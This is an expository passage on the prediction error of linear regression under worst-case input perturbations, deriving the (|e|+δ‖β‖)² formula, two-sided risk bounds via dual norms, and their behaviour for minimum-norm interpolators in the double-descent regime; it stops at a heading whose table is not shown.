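# Prediction error of linear regression under adversarial input perturbations, and its bounds in terms of parameter norm

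## Linear regression and an adversary who changes the inputs

Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to those measurements that pushes the prediction as far from the true value as possible. In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro and Schön (2022) bound the error under attack from below and above in terms of the error without an attack and the size of the coefficients, which are the weights in the sum. Much of what statisticians know about ordinary regression therefore also applies to regression under attack.

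### The model and its errors

A medical dataset that Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use for illustration covers n = 442 diabetes patients. For each patient it holds m = 10 features (age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements) and one outcome y, a measure of how the disease has progressed. A linear model predicts the outcome as

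xᵀβ = x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + xₘβₘ

where x is the list of a patient's features and β the list of coefficients. Practitioners usually add a constant term, but subtracting the mean from every feature and from the outcome removes the need for one.

The residual is the difference y − xᵀβ between outcome and prediction, and its square is the squared error. Squaring makes large misses expensive: a residual twice as large costs four times as much. The training error is the average squared error over the n observations from which the analyst fits the coefficients:

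(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)²

What matters in use is the error on new cases. The standard risk is

R(β) = E[(y − xᵀβ)²]

where E stands for the average over new cases from the same population as the training data. The training error tends to be the smaller of the two, because the analyst chose the coefficients to suit the training data. With more features than observations it can fall to zero while the standard risk stays large.

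Part of the standard risk is unavoidable. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ², and the features are independent standard normal variables. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, show that the standard risk is then σ² plus the squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients. Only the distance can shrink with more data. The paper divides every risk by the number of features, so its figures need rescaling before a comparison.

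### What the adversary knows and does

The attack happens after the analyst has fitted the coefficients β, which then stay fixed. For a new case with features x and outcome y, the adversary knows β, x and y, and adds a shift Δx to the features before the model computes its prediction. The size of the shift may not exceed the attack budget δ. The adversary does not change the training data or the outcome. For example, misreporting a patient's blood pressure does not change the patient's disease.

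In the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (2025), this is an evasion attack because it modifies inputs at deployment. An attack that interferes with training is called a poisoning attack. The attacker here is a white-box attacker, meaning one with full knowledge of the system.

The least realistic part of the set-up is that the adversary knows the outcome y. The adversary uses y to tell whether the model already predicts too low or too high, and does the most harm by pushing the prediction further in the same direction. An adversary who knew β and x but not y would have to guess the direction, and a wrong guess could improve the prediction. The error under the fully informed adversary is therefore an upper bound on the error that less informed adversaries can cause with the same budget.

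The adversarial risk is the average squared error when every new input receives its own worst shift:

E[ max (y − (x + Δx)ᵀβ)² ], with the maximum over all shifts Δx of size at most δ

The adversarial risk is never lower than the standard risk, because the adversary can always choose a shift of zero. The two risks are equal at δ = 0, but for positive δ different coefficients can minimise them. For normally distributed features and a limit on the Euclidean length of the shift, Javanmard and colleagues found a tradeoff between the two risks that persists even with unlimited data and computing power. The true coefficients minimise the standard risk, but a shrunken copy of them has a lower adversarial risk.

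### Norms and dual norms

"Size" needs a definition, both for the shift and for the coefficients. A norm is a rule that assigns a length to a list of numbers, and three norms suffice for most of what follows. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. The ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For the vector (3, −4) they are

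‖(3, −4)‖₁ = 3 + 4 = 7, ‖(3, −4)‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5, ‖(3, −4)‖∞ = 4.

All three belong to the ℓp family. For p ≥ 1, the ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and the ℓ∞ norm is its limit as p grows. An ℓp attack is one whose shift has a bounded ℓp norm.

A shift Δx changes the prediction by Δxᵀβ, whatever the original input was. The adversary therefore has the same simple problem for every input, which is to find the shift within the budget that changes the prediction the most. Suppose β = (3, −4), the budget is δ = 0.1, and the adversary wants to lower the prediction.

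| Attack | Limit on the shift | Worst shift | Change in prediction | Norm of β that governs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | absolute changes add up to at most 0.1 | (0, 0.1) | −0.4 | ℓ∞, equal to 4 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length at most 0.1 | (−0.06, 0.08) | −0.5 | ℓ2, equal to 5 |
| ℓ∞ | each feature changes by at most 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.7 | ℓ1, equal to 7 |

Under an ℓ1 limit, the adversary does best by changing only the feature with the largest coefficient. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best shift is proportional to the coefficients. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each feature separately, so the adversary moves every feature by the full 0.1, in the direction given by the sign of its coefficient.

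In each row the change is the budget times a norm of β. Only for the ℓ2 attack is this the same norm that limits the shift. Mathematicians call the norm that governs the change the dual of the norm that limits the shift:

‖β‖∗ = max |vᵀβ|, with the maximum over all vectors v of size at most 1

The dual norm of β is the largest change in prediction per unit of attack budget. The dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals. From here on, "parameter norm" means the dual norm of β for the given attack, unless the text names another norm. Ribeiro and Schön combine it with the residual into an exact formula for the error under attack.

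With two features the choice of norm makes little difference. With many it can decide the outcome, because for m coefficients

‖β‖₂ ≤ ‖β‖₁ ≤ √m ‖β‖₂.

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are equal when only one coefficient is nonzero. Their ratio is largest when all coefficients have the same absolute value. With 10,000 features, the ℓ1 norm is then 100 times the ℓ2 norm. A regression may therefore look robust to an ℓ2 attack but be very fragile against an ℓ∞ attack with the same δ.

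### What a budget means for real measurements

An ℓ∞ budget resembles the tolerance of an instrument. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the example of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. Ideally, a model would not react to changes that small. The ℓ∞ adversary, however, can change every pixel at once by up to the tolerance, in the worst possible combination.

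An ℓ2 budget δ limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so all features share it. With ten features and δ = 0.1, the adversary can move one feature by 0.1 or all ten by about 0.03 each. An ℓ∞ adversary with δ = 0.1 can move all ten by 0.1 each, a shift of Euclidean length about 0.32. Equal values of δ in different norms therefore do not allow equally strong attacks.

Either budget makes sense only if the features share a scale. A single δ for both years of age and millimetres of mercury would be arbitrary, so analysts commonly divide each feature by its standard deviation first. Even then, some permitted shifts describe impossible patients, because sex takes only two values in the data and serum measurements tend to move together. The mathematics does not include these constraints, so the adversary is again stronger than a real one.

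The choice of units also affects the result, so a parameter norm means little unless one knows how large the inputs are. Ribeiro and Schön consider dividing all inputs by a factor η and multiplying the coefficients by η. The predictions and the standard risk stay the same, but the parameter norm becomes η times as large, and an attack with budget δ on the new inputs does as much damage as an attack with budget ηδ on the old ones.

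The size of δ relative to the input matters when the number of features, m, varies. If the features are isotropic, meaning they have mean zero, variance one and no correlation with each other, the average squared Euclidean length of the input is m, so a fixed δ becomes smaller relative to the input as features are added. To compensate, δ can grow like √m, in step with the Euclidean length, or like √(log m), the rate at which the largest single entry grows if extreme values are rare enough. Ribeiro and Schön regard both choices as natural, and the two can lead to quite different conclusions about whether extra features help or harm.

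### Three ways to choose the coefficients

Least squares, the classical method, chooses the coefficients that minimize training error. Three variants of it often appear in research on adversarial attacks, and each controls the size of the coefficients differently.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm, with a strength λ that the analyst sets. It minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + λ‖β‖₂².

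The lasso penalises the ℓ1 norm instead and minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + λ‖β‖₁.

The minimum-norm interpolator has no penalty. It applies when the features are numerous enough for many coefficient vectors to fit the training data exactly, and it is the smallest of these vectors:

minimise ‖β‖ subject to xᵢᵀβ = yᵢ for every training observation i.

Unless stated otherwise, the norm here is ℓ2. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) study the minimum ℓ2-norm solution under the name "ridgeless" regression in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Ribeiro (2023) points out in *Overparametrized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* that gradient descent, a common algorithm that improves the coefficients in small steps, converges to this solution in linear regression. It must start from zero to do so.

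A case with one observation and two features shows the differences. Let x = (1, 2) and y = 5. Any coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 5 fit exactly. The solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (1, 2), which uses both features, and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0, 2.5), which uses only the second. Ridge regression with λ = 5 gives (0.5, 1), half the minimum ℓ2-norm solution. The lasso with λ = 4 gives (0, 2), and it is best known for setting coefficients to exactly zero in this way. As λ goes to zero, ridge regression approaches the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator and the lasso approaches the minimum ℓ1-norm one. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) uses this connection to relate both methods to adversarial training, in which the analyst fits the coefficients to training inputs under worst-case perturbations.

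### Why researchers study linear models

Interest in adversarial perturbations began with neural networks that misclassified images after changes too small for people to notice. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause these errors, whereas early explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Their argument uses the ℓ∞ attack from the table above on many features. If the m coefficients have average absolute value a, an adversary who moves every feature by δ in the right direction changes the weighted sum by δ·a·m, which grows in proportion to m even though no feature moves by more than δ. Random errors of the same size have much less effect because they mostly cancel. If each feature moves up or down by δ at random, the typical change in the sum is δ‖β‖₂, while the adversary's change is δ‖β‖₁. For an image of 784 pixels with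 coefficients of equal absolute value, the adversary's change is 28 times as large.

The same paper also tests logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, on telling handwritten threes from sevens. The model misclassified 1.6% of the clean images, but 99% when every pixel could change by a quarter of the range from black to white. Applying the same method to linear approximations of deep networks fooled them too, which the paper presents as evidence that these networks are also too linear.

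*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted", but later measurements have weakened it for neural networks. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial counterpart. Under a strict reading of the linear explanation, both ends should lie on the same piece. The line crossed many pieces, and in normally trained networks it typically crossed more than a line in a random direction did. The slopes along the line differed from the slope at the start by more than 250% on average, so a milder reading, in which the slope stays roughly constant, fails too. These findings don't affect linear models, because the linear approximation is the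 model itself and the calculation is exact.

The calculation assumes that the average coefficient stays the same size as features are added, which may not hold. If m features all carry the same information, a regression can give each of them a coefficient of 1/m, and the ℓ1 norm is then 1 for any m. At a fixed budget, a larger ℓ1 norm of the fitted coefficients makes a regression more fragile against an ℓ∞ attack, and the number of features matters only through its effect on that norm.

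## How much error an adversary can add

The parameter norm determines how far an adversary can move a prediction. The damage also depends on how wrong the prediction already was, because squaring makes an extra unit of error more expensive when the residual is large. Write e = y − xᵀβ for the residual before the attack, and ‖β‖ without a subscript for the parameter norm. The worst squared error that an adversary with budget δ can cause is then

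max (y − (x + Δx)ᵀβ)² = (|e| + δ‖β‖)², with the maximum over all shifts Δx of size at most δ.

Ribeiro and Schön prove this for every ℓp attack, including p = 1 and p = ∞, and Ribeiro and colleagues state it for any norm and its dual.

### Proof of the formula

A shift Δx changes the residual from e to e − Δxᵀβ, so the adversary affects the error only through r = Δxᵀβ, the change in the prediction. The proof consists of finding the values r can take and then the one that gives the largest error.

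Hölder's inequality limits r. It holds for any p and q with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and it bounds the product of two vectors by the ℓp norm of one times the ℓq norm of the other:

|Δxᵀβ| ≤ ‖Δx‖ · ‖β‖.

For the ℓ∞ attack, the bound holds because the sum of the products Δxᵢβᵢ is at most the sum of their absolute values, and replacing every |Δxᵢ| by the largest gives max|Δxᵢ| times the ℓ1 norm of β. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, we first rescale both vectors to have norm 1. We then apply Young's inequality, ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q for non-negative a and b, to |Δxᵢ| and |βᵢ| for each feature. The right-hand sides sum to 1/p + 1/q = 1, which is the bound for vectors of norm 1. Undoing the rescaling gives the general case.

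Since the shift has size at most δ, r lies between −δ‖β‖ and δ‖β‖. The next step is to find a shift that reaches these limits. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the adversary moves feature i in proportion to

sign(βᵢ) · |βᵢ|^(q/p)

and scales the whole shift to size δ. The exponent q/p equals 1/(p − 1). At p = 2 it is 1, so the shift is proportional to the coefficients. As p grows, the exponent falls to zero and all features with nonzero coefficients move by the same amount, which is the ℓ∞ attack. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the shift concentrates on the largest coefficient.

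In the ℓ1 attack, the adversary puts the whole budget on the input whose coefficient is largest in absolute value. Ribeiro and Schön's printed construction for this case omits the absolute value. For β = (3, −4) and δ = 0.1, it would select the 3 and change the prediction by 0.3, although a change of 0.4 is possible. The formula still holds because it only requires that some shift reaches the limit.

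What remains is the choice of sign. The adversary wants to make (e − r)² as large as possible, and so picks the r that lies furthest from e:

- If e is positive, the model predicts too low. The adversary takes r = −δ‖β‖, which lowers the prediction further, and the residual becomes e + δ‖β‖.
- If e is negative, the model predicts too high. The adversary takes r = δ‖β‖, and the residual becomes e − δ‖β‖.
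- If e is zero, both directions are equally harmful.

In every case the new residual has absolute value |e| + δ‖β‖, and squaring it gives the formula.

The proof also shows how to construct the attack. The adversary can compute a single shift from β and apply either that shift or its opposite to each case, using the features and outcome only to choose between the two. For a neural network, the worst shift may have no closed form, and Xing, Song and Cheng (2020) point out in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* that the analyst must then approximate it with an extra round of optimisation.

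### A worked case

Suppose β = (3, −4), and a new case has features x = (2, 1) and outcome y = 3. The model predicts 3·2 − 4·1 = 2, so the residual and the squared error are both 1. With δ = 0.1, the three attacks have the following effects.

| Attack | Worst shift | Shifted features | New prediction | New residual | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, 0.1) | (2, 1.1) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.96 |
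| ℓ2 | (−0.06, 0.08) | (1.94, 1.08) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.1, 0.1) | (1.9, 1.1) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.89 |

If the outcome were 1, the residual would be −1 and every shift would change sign, but the squared errors would be the same. An ℓ2 adversary who chose the wrong sign would reduce the error to 0.25.

Multiplying out the formula separates the damage into two parts:

(|e| + δ‖β‖)² = e² + 2δ‖β‖|e| + δ²‖β‖²

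The last term is the same for every example. The middle term, usually called the cross term, grows with the size of the residual. With δ‖β‖ = 0.5, the attack adds 0.25 to the squared error of a perfect prediction, 1.25 if the residual is 1, and 10.25 if the residual is 10. So the adversary adds the most squared error where the prediction is already worst, although the relative increase is smallest there.

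### From one case to the average

Averaging over new cases gives the adversarial risk:

adversarial risk = R + 2δ‖β‖ · E|e| + δ²‖β‖²

The adversarial risk at a given δ depends on the standard risk R, the mean absolute residual E|e| and the parameter norm. An analyst can estimate the first two from a test set and compute the third from the coefficients, then plot the adversarial risk as a function of δ without simulating any attacks.

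Theoretical work is less convenient, because the literature on regression has many results about R and about the size of the coefficients but fewer about the mean absolute residual. Ribeiro and Schön therefore replace E|e| by the limits between which it must lie. It cannot be negative. It also cannot exceed √R, because R − (E|e|)² is the variance of |e|, and a variance is never negative. (This is a special case of Jensen's inequality.) Substituting 0 and √R for E|e| gives the two-sided bound:

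R + δ²‖β‖² ≤ adversarial risk ≤ (√R + δ‖β‖)²

If the standard risk is small, the adversarial risk is large exactly when δ‖β‖ is large. One can therefore tell whether an accurate regression is fragile by looking only at its coefficients.

The upper bound is never more than twice the lower one. For any numbers a and b, 2ab ≤ a² + b², so (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²). With a = √R and b = δ‖β‖, this means that

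1 ≤ adversarial risk / (R + δ²‖β‖²) ≤ 2.

The factor of two holds for any number of features, any sample size and any data distribution with finite standard risk. For an ℓ2 attack, the denominator resembles the ridge regression objective, and this resemblance matters for the choice of penalty.

The lower bound is also the exact risk under a weaker adversary. Suppose the adversary knows β but neither x nor y, and flips a coin to choose between the worst shift and its opposite. The squared error is (e + δ‖β‖)² half of the time and (e − δ‖β‖)² the other half, which averages to e² + δ²‖β‖². Averaging over all cases gives a risk of R + δ²‖β‖². The assumption that the adversary knows the outcome is unrealistic, but it at most doubles the risk compared with this weaker adversary.

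Taking the square root of the upper bound gives a version in the units of the outcome:

√(adversarial risk) − √R ≤ δ‖β‖

The left side is the increase in the root mean squared error, a common measure of typical prediction error. If a model has a root mean squared error of 50 points and δ‖β‖ is 10 points, an attack cannot raise the error above 60. Ribeiro and colleagues also give an upper bound on δ‖β‖, δ‖β‖ ≤ √(adversarial risk − R), which follows from the lower bound on the adversarial risk. Someone who measures both risks can therefore bound δ‖β‖ from above and below without seeing the coefficients.

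So far β has been fixed, but in practice it depends on the noise in the training data, and many theorems give only averages of R and ‖β‖² over that noise. The two-sided bound has the same form when these averages replace R and ‖β‖². The lower bound carries over directly. For the upper bound, Ribeiro and Schön use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product of two quantities is at most the product of their root mean squares.

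### When the bounds are close to the truth

The upper bound is exact when all residuals have the same absolute value, because E|e| then equals √R. The lower bound is exact only if R or δ‖β‖ is zero. The adversarial risk comes close to the lower bound when the model's errors are nearly zero on most cases and very large on a few.

The table compares five residual distributions. Each has mean zero and R = 1, and δ‖β‖ is 0.5, so the bounds are 1.25 and 2.25 in every row.

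| Distribution of the residuals | Mean absolute residual | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always +1 or −1 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Uniform | 0.87 | 2.12 |
| Normal | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| Laplace (a sharp peak and heavier tails) | 0.71 | 1.96 |
| Zero in 99% of cases, otherwise +10 or −10 | 0.10 | 1.35 |

For the first four shapes, the adversarial risk is in the upper part of the range, so the upper bound would usually be a better guess than the lower bound.

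The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is 1 + 2t/(1 + t²), where t = δ‖β‖/√R. Here δ‖β‖ is the largest change the adversary can make to a prediction, and √R is the ordinary error. The ratio is largest, at 2, when these are equal. It is 1.8 when one is twice the other and about 1.2 when one is ten times the other, so the bounds are tightest for very weak and very strong attacks.

A factor of two between the bounds doesn't matter when the question is whether the adversarial risk grows without limit as features are added, but it can matter a great deal when choosing between two similar models. Suppose model A has R = 1 and δ‖β‖ = 0.5, and model B has R = 1.5 and δ‖β‖ = 0.2. The bounds are 1.25 and 2.25 for A, and 1.54 and 2.03 for B. A has the smaller lower bound but the larger upper bound, so the bounds don't show which model is better under attack. The exact formula does, once the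 mean absolute residuals are known. If both models have normal residuals, B is slightly better, with an adversarial risk of 1.93 against 2.05.

### Normally distributed residuals

For a normal variable with mean zero and variance R, the mean absolute value is √(2R/π), or about 0.80√R. The adversarial risk is then

R + δ²‖β‖² + 2δ‖β‖√(2R/π).

The upper and lower bounds differ by 2δ‖β‖√R. The exact value therefore lies a fraction √(2/π), about 80%, of the way from the lower bound to the upper:

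adversarial risk = (1 − √(2/π)) · lower bound + √(2/π) · upper bound

Ribeiro's slides from June 2022 give the same expression with the two weights swapped. With R = 1 and δ‖β‖ = 0.5, the swapped version gives 1.45 instead of the correct 2.05, which underestimates the error the attack adds to R by more than half.

Residuals are normal whenever the features are jointly normal and the outcome is a weighted sum of them plus independent normal noise, because the residual is then a weighted sum of jointly normal variables. This holds for any choice of coefficients, so the formula also applies to badly fitted models.

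With an exact expression, we can calculate how much accuracy is worth giving up for robustness. Suppose the features are isotropic, the true coefficients have Euclidean length 1, the noise has variance 1, and an ℓ2 adversary has budget δ = 0.5. The true coefficients have a standard risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of 2.05. Halving them raises the standard risk to 1.25, because the model misses half of the signal, but it also halves the parameter norm, so the adversarial risk falls to 1.76. This is close to the lowest possible adversarial risk, which requires multiplying the true coefficients by about 0.52.

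The best coefficients shrink as the budget grows, and Xing and colleagues prove that beyond some budget they are all zero. A model with zero coefficients ignores its inputs, so attacks on them cannot affect it and its standard and adversarial risks are equal. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) puts the point at which the two risks meet at δ = √(π/2), about 1.25. The formula above gives the same number for isotropic features and outcomes without noise. Noise lowers it, to 0.89 in the example. These budgets are small compared with the length of a typical input, which is 10 for 100 isotropic features. If an adversary can shift such an input by an eighth of its length, using the features does not reduce the average error.

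### Why random errors do much less harm

Measurement errors also shift the inputs, but they do so without regard to the coefficients. Consider a shift of Euclidean length δ in a direction drawn at random, with all directions equally likely. The ℓ2 adversary moves the prediction by δ‖β‖₂ with a shift of this length. The random shift typically moves it by only

δ‖β‖₂ / √m.

This follows from symmetry. The squared components of the shift along m perpendicular directions, one of them parallel to β, add up to δ². No direction is special, so each squared component averages δ²/m. Only the component along β changes the prediction, so the mean square of the change is ‖β‖₂²δ²/m. This result is the simplest case of a lemma on random projections that Ribeiro and Schön use for a different purpose.

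Random shifts are unrelated to the sign of the residual, so the cross term averages out and the risk is R + δ²‖β‖₂²/m. For an image of 784 pixels with R = 1 and δ‖β‖₂ = 0.5, the three kinds of shift compare as follows:

- A random shift raises the risk from 1 to 1.0003.
- A shift along β with a random sign raises it to 1.25.
- The worst shift raises it to 2.05 if the residuals are normal.

Knowing the coefficients therefore helps the adversary far more than knowing the sign of the residual. The advantage from knowing the coefficients grows with the number of features, while knowing the sign can at most double the risk.

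With many features, a random shift rarely changes the prediction nearly as much as an adversary can. The change it causes is close to normally distributed, with standard deviation δ‖β‖₂/√m. In the image example, fewer than one random shift in 10,000 would move the prediction at least a seventh as far as the adversary can. A model can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still be very fragile under attack. The difference is smaller in a regression with few features. With the ten features of the diabetes data, the adversary's change is only about three times the typical random one.

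For ℓ∞ attacks, the adversary's advantage over random errors is the ratio of the coefficients' ℓ1 norm to their ℓ2 norm. If only one coefficient is nonzero, this ratio is 1 and the advantage disappears. A random change of ±δ in that feature is as large as the adversary's, and it goes in the harmful direction half of the time.

### Earlier versions of the formula

The Gaussian case came first, in February 2020, when Javanmard and colleagues stated it for ℓ2 attacks on isotropic normal features. Their expression is the one above, apart from its scaling.

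Xing and colleagues extended it in August 2020 to normal features that may be correlated and have different variances. Only R changes: it is still the noise variance plus the squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients, but the distance now weights each direction by how much the features vary along it. The norm of β in the other terms is still the Euclidean length, because the adversary's budget does not depend on how the features vary. A direction in which the data hardly vary therefore adds little to the standard risk, even if the coefficients are badly wrong there, but the adversary can exploit it in full. Xing and colleagues say they assume normal features mainly to get an explicit expression, and that most of their results hold without the assumption.

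Ribeiro and Schön removed the restrictions to normal data and the ℓ2 norm, but lost some precision because their two-sided bound does not specify the mean absolute residual. They argue that this tradeoff is practical because exact results for fitted models often have no closed form, and readers have to solve polynomial or integral equations to learn anything from them. The bound lets readers reuse existing results on R and ‖β‖, and it separates the two causes of a high adversarial risk, which a single exact expression can hide.

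Goodfellow and colleagues already had a version for classifiers, which predict a category rather than a number, in 2014. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2019), Yin and colleagues used a similar reformulation to study ℓ∞ attacks on linear classifiers. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit labels assigned by coin flips. A family that fits them well can also fit accidents of the training data, so its training error is a poor guide to its error on new cases. According to Ribeiro and Schön, the 2019 paper bounds the complexity under attack above and below by constant multiples of a simpler sum, much as Ribeiro and Schön do for the risk. Yin and colleagues also found that the complexity under attack necessarily depends on the number of features unless the norm of the weights is bounded.

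### Other ways to measure error

The squared error is only one possible loss, the general name for a function that turns a prediction and an outcome into a penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that for any convex loss (with a mild continuity condition) the worst shift still moves the prediction by exactly δ‖β‖ in one direction or the other. If L is the loss as a function of the prediction,

max L((x + Δx)ᵀβ) = the larger of L(xᵀβ + δ‖β‖) and L(xᵀβ − δ‖β‖).

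The predictions the adversary can reach form an interval of length 2δ‖β‖ centered on the original prediction. Because a convex loss curves upwards, it is largest at one end of this interval. Ribeiro and colleagues reach the same conclusion more technically, by writing the loss as the upper envelope of straight lines and solving the adversary's problem for each line.

For regression losses that grow with the size of the residual, the adversary again adds δ‖β‖ to |e|. The absolute error is an especially simple example, since its average under attack is

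E|e| + δ‖β‖.

This equality holds for any distribution of the data, so no bounds are needed. The increase in mean absolute error can be calculated directly from the parameter norm. The attack adds the same amount to the absolute error of every case, but it adds more to the squared error of cases where the model's error is already large.

In classification with two categories, coded as y = 1 and y = −1, the model predicts the sign of xᵀβ. The product y·xᵀβ, called the margin, is positive when the prediction is correct and large when a correctly classified case is far from the boundary. The usual losses fall as the margin rises, so the worst attack reduces every margin by the maximum amount, δ‖β‖. Under the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), a case with margin 1 has a loss of 0.31, which rises to 0.47 under attack when δ‖β‖ = 0.5. The adversary can push any case with a margin below δ‖β‖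 to the wrong side of the boundary. The worst shift depends only on the label, so it is the same for every case in a category.

The general theorem requires a convex loss, but Ribeiro and colleagues also apply it to principal component analysis, where the loss is not convex. Principal component analysis summarises data by their projections onto a few directions, and the loss in this application is −z², where z is the projection onto a direction p. Their formula for the worst-case loss, −(|z| − δ‖p‖)², is correct when |z| is at least δ‖p‖. When |z| is smaller, the adversary can raise the loss to its maximum, zero, by moving the projection to zero, and the formula gives too low a value.

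If a model is not linear in its inputs, usually no single norm gives the exact range of predictions an adversary can reach. A limit on how steeply the model's output can change with its input still gives an upper bound of the same form, but not a matching lower bound.

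## Least squares with more features than observations

To use the two-sided bound, an analyst needs the standard risk and the parameter norm. Statisticians have worked out both for the minimum-norm interpolator, at least when the features are isotropic and the outcome is a weighted sum of them plus noise:

y = xᵀβ₀ + ε

Here β₀ is the vector of true coefficients, r is its Euclidean length, and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the features. The fitted coefficients are still β. The ratio of features to training observations is γ = m/n. Least squares normally has a single solution when γ < 1, and the minimum-norm interpolator is used when γ > 1.

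### Double descent

Statistics textbooks traditionally describe the error on new data as a U-shaped function of model size. A model that is too small misses part of the signal, and one that is too large fits the noise. On this account, a model large enough to fit the training data exactly should predict badly.

In 2018 Belkin and co-workers pointed out that the error of neural networks and random forests often peaks near the size at which the model can first fit the training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. They called this double descent. Hastie and colleagues proved that the second descent also occurs in least squares, where one can calculate the whole error curve.

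The peak occurs because, with as many features as observations, there is normally only one exact fit, however large its coefficients are. Adding another feature can never increase the smallest possible norm of an exact fit, because the old solution still fits if the new feature gets a coefficient of zero. Usually the norm falls, because the solution can fit the data with smaller coefficients spread over more features.

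### Signal and noise in the fitted coefficients

Ribeiro and Schön split the fitted coefficients into two parts. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let ε now stand for the list of training noises. Then

β = Φβ₀ + X⁺ε

where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, which turns a list of outcomes into the shortest coefficient vector that fits them. The matrix Φ = X⁺X projects the true coefficients onto the row space, the set of all weighted sums of training inputs. The interpolator always lies in this set. A component perpendicular to every training input would leave the training predictions unchanged and only make the vector longer.

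In the earlier example with a single observation, x = (1, 2), suppose the true coefficients are (3, 1). Without noise, the outcome is 5 and the interpolator is (1, 2), the projection of (3, 1) onto the direction of x. The missing part, (2, −1), is perpendicular to x, so the data contain no information about it. If the noise is 1, the outcome is 6 and the interpolator becomes (1.2, 2.4), where the extra (0.2, 0.4) comes from fitting the noise.

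Let V be the average squared length of the fitted noise. For isotropic features, averaging over the training noise gives

average of ‖β‖₂² = ‖Φβ₀‖₂² + V

average of R = (r² − ‖Φβ₀‖₂²) + V + σ²

The products of signal and noise disappear from these averages because the noise has mean zero. Fitted noise raises both the risk and the norm. Retained signal lowers the risk but raises the norm, so under attack it reduces one part of the error and increases another. The last σ² is the variance of the noise in the new outcome. Hastie and colleagues leave it out because they compare predictions with the noiseless value xᵀβ₀.

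### The limits for large samples

If the features have no preferred direction, the fraction of the signal that the interpolator keeps depends only on the numbers of observations and features. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) gives k/d as the approximate squared length of a unit vector after projection from d dimensions onto a random k-dimensional subspace. The row space has n dimensions out of m, so the projection keeps r²n/m, or r²/γ. With ten features per observation, the interpolator retains a tenth of the squared length of the true coefficients.

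The fitted noise also shrinks as features are added. When m is much larger than n, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and each has a squared length of about m. Fitting a noise value εᵢ then takes a component of length |εᵢ|/√m along the i-th input, and the squares of these n lengths add up to about σ²n/m. Near m = n, some combinations of the training inputs almost cancel out, and fitting noise along them takes very large coefficients. For normal features, the exact average is V = σ²n/(m − n − 1) when m exceeds n + 1.

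Hastie and colleagues give the limits as n and m grow with a fixed ratio γ, assuming independent features with slightly more than four finite moments and a fixed r. Adding σ² to their risk gives the following limits.

| | Standard risk R | Squared norm ‖β‖₂² |
|---|---|---|
| γ below 1 | σ²γ/(1 − γ) + σ² | r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ) |
| γ above 1 | r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) + σ² | r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1) |

Both quantities grow without limit as γ approaches 1 from either side. Below 1, the regression loses no signal, so the standard risk rises from the start. Above 1, the fitted noise shrinks and the lost signal grows as γ increases.

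Which of these changes wins depends on the strength of the signal. If r is at most σ, the standard risk falls throughout and approaches r² + σ² from above. This is the risk of a model that predicts zero for everyone. If r is larger than σ, the risk first falls below r² + σ² and then climbs back towards it. Setting the derivative to zero gives r/γ = σ/(γ − 1), so the local minimum is at

γ = r/(r − σ).

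Ribeiro and Schön place the minimum beyond the peak at r/(r + σ), which cannot be right because the peak is at 1 and r/(r + σ) is below 1. Hastie and colleagues give the correct value.

At the minimum, the standard risk is 2rσ, which is (r − σ)² less than the risk of predicting zero. With r² = 2 and σ² = 1, the minimum is at γ ≈ 3.4, where the risk is 2.83, compared with 3 for predicting zero. Ordinary least squares has a lower risk than 2.83 whenever γ is below about 0.65. For these features, an analyst who can choose should therefore collect more observations than features.

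The formulas also keep r fixed as m grows, so adding features adds no signal. In practice, new variables may capture signal that the old ones missed. Hastie and colleagues also study this case and find that the lowest risk can then occur above γ = 1. The lowest risk can also occur above γ = 1 when many features are noisy measurements of a few hidden factors.

### Euclidean attacks

We can substitute the limits into the two-sided bound. The table uses r² = 2 and σ² = 1. Its last two columns give the adversarial risk for normal features and noise, computed from the exact formula for normal residuals.

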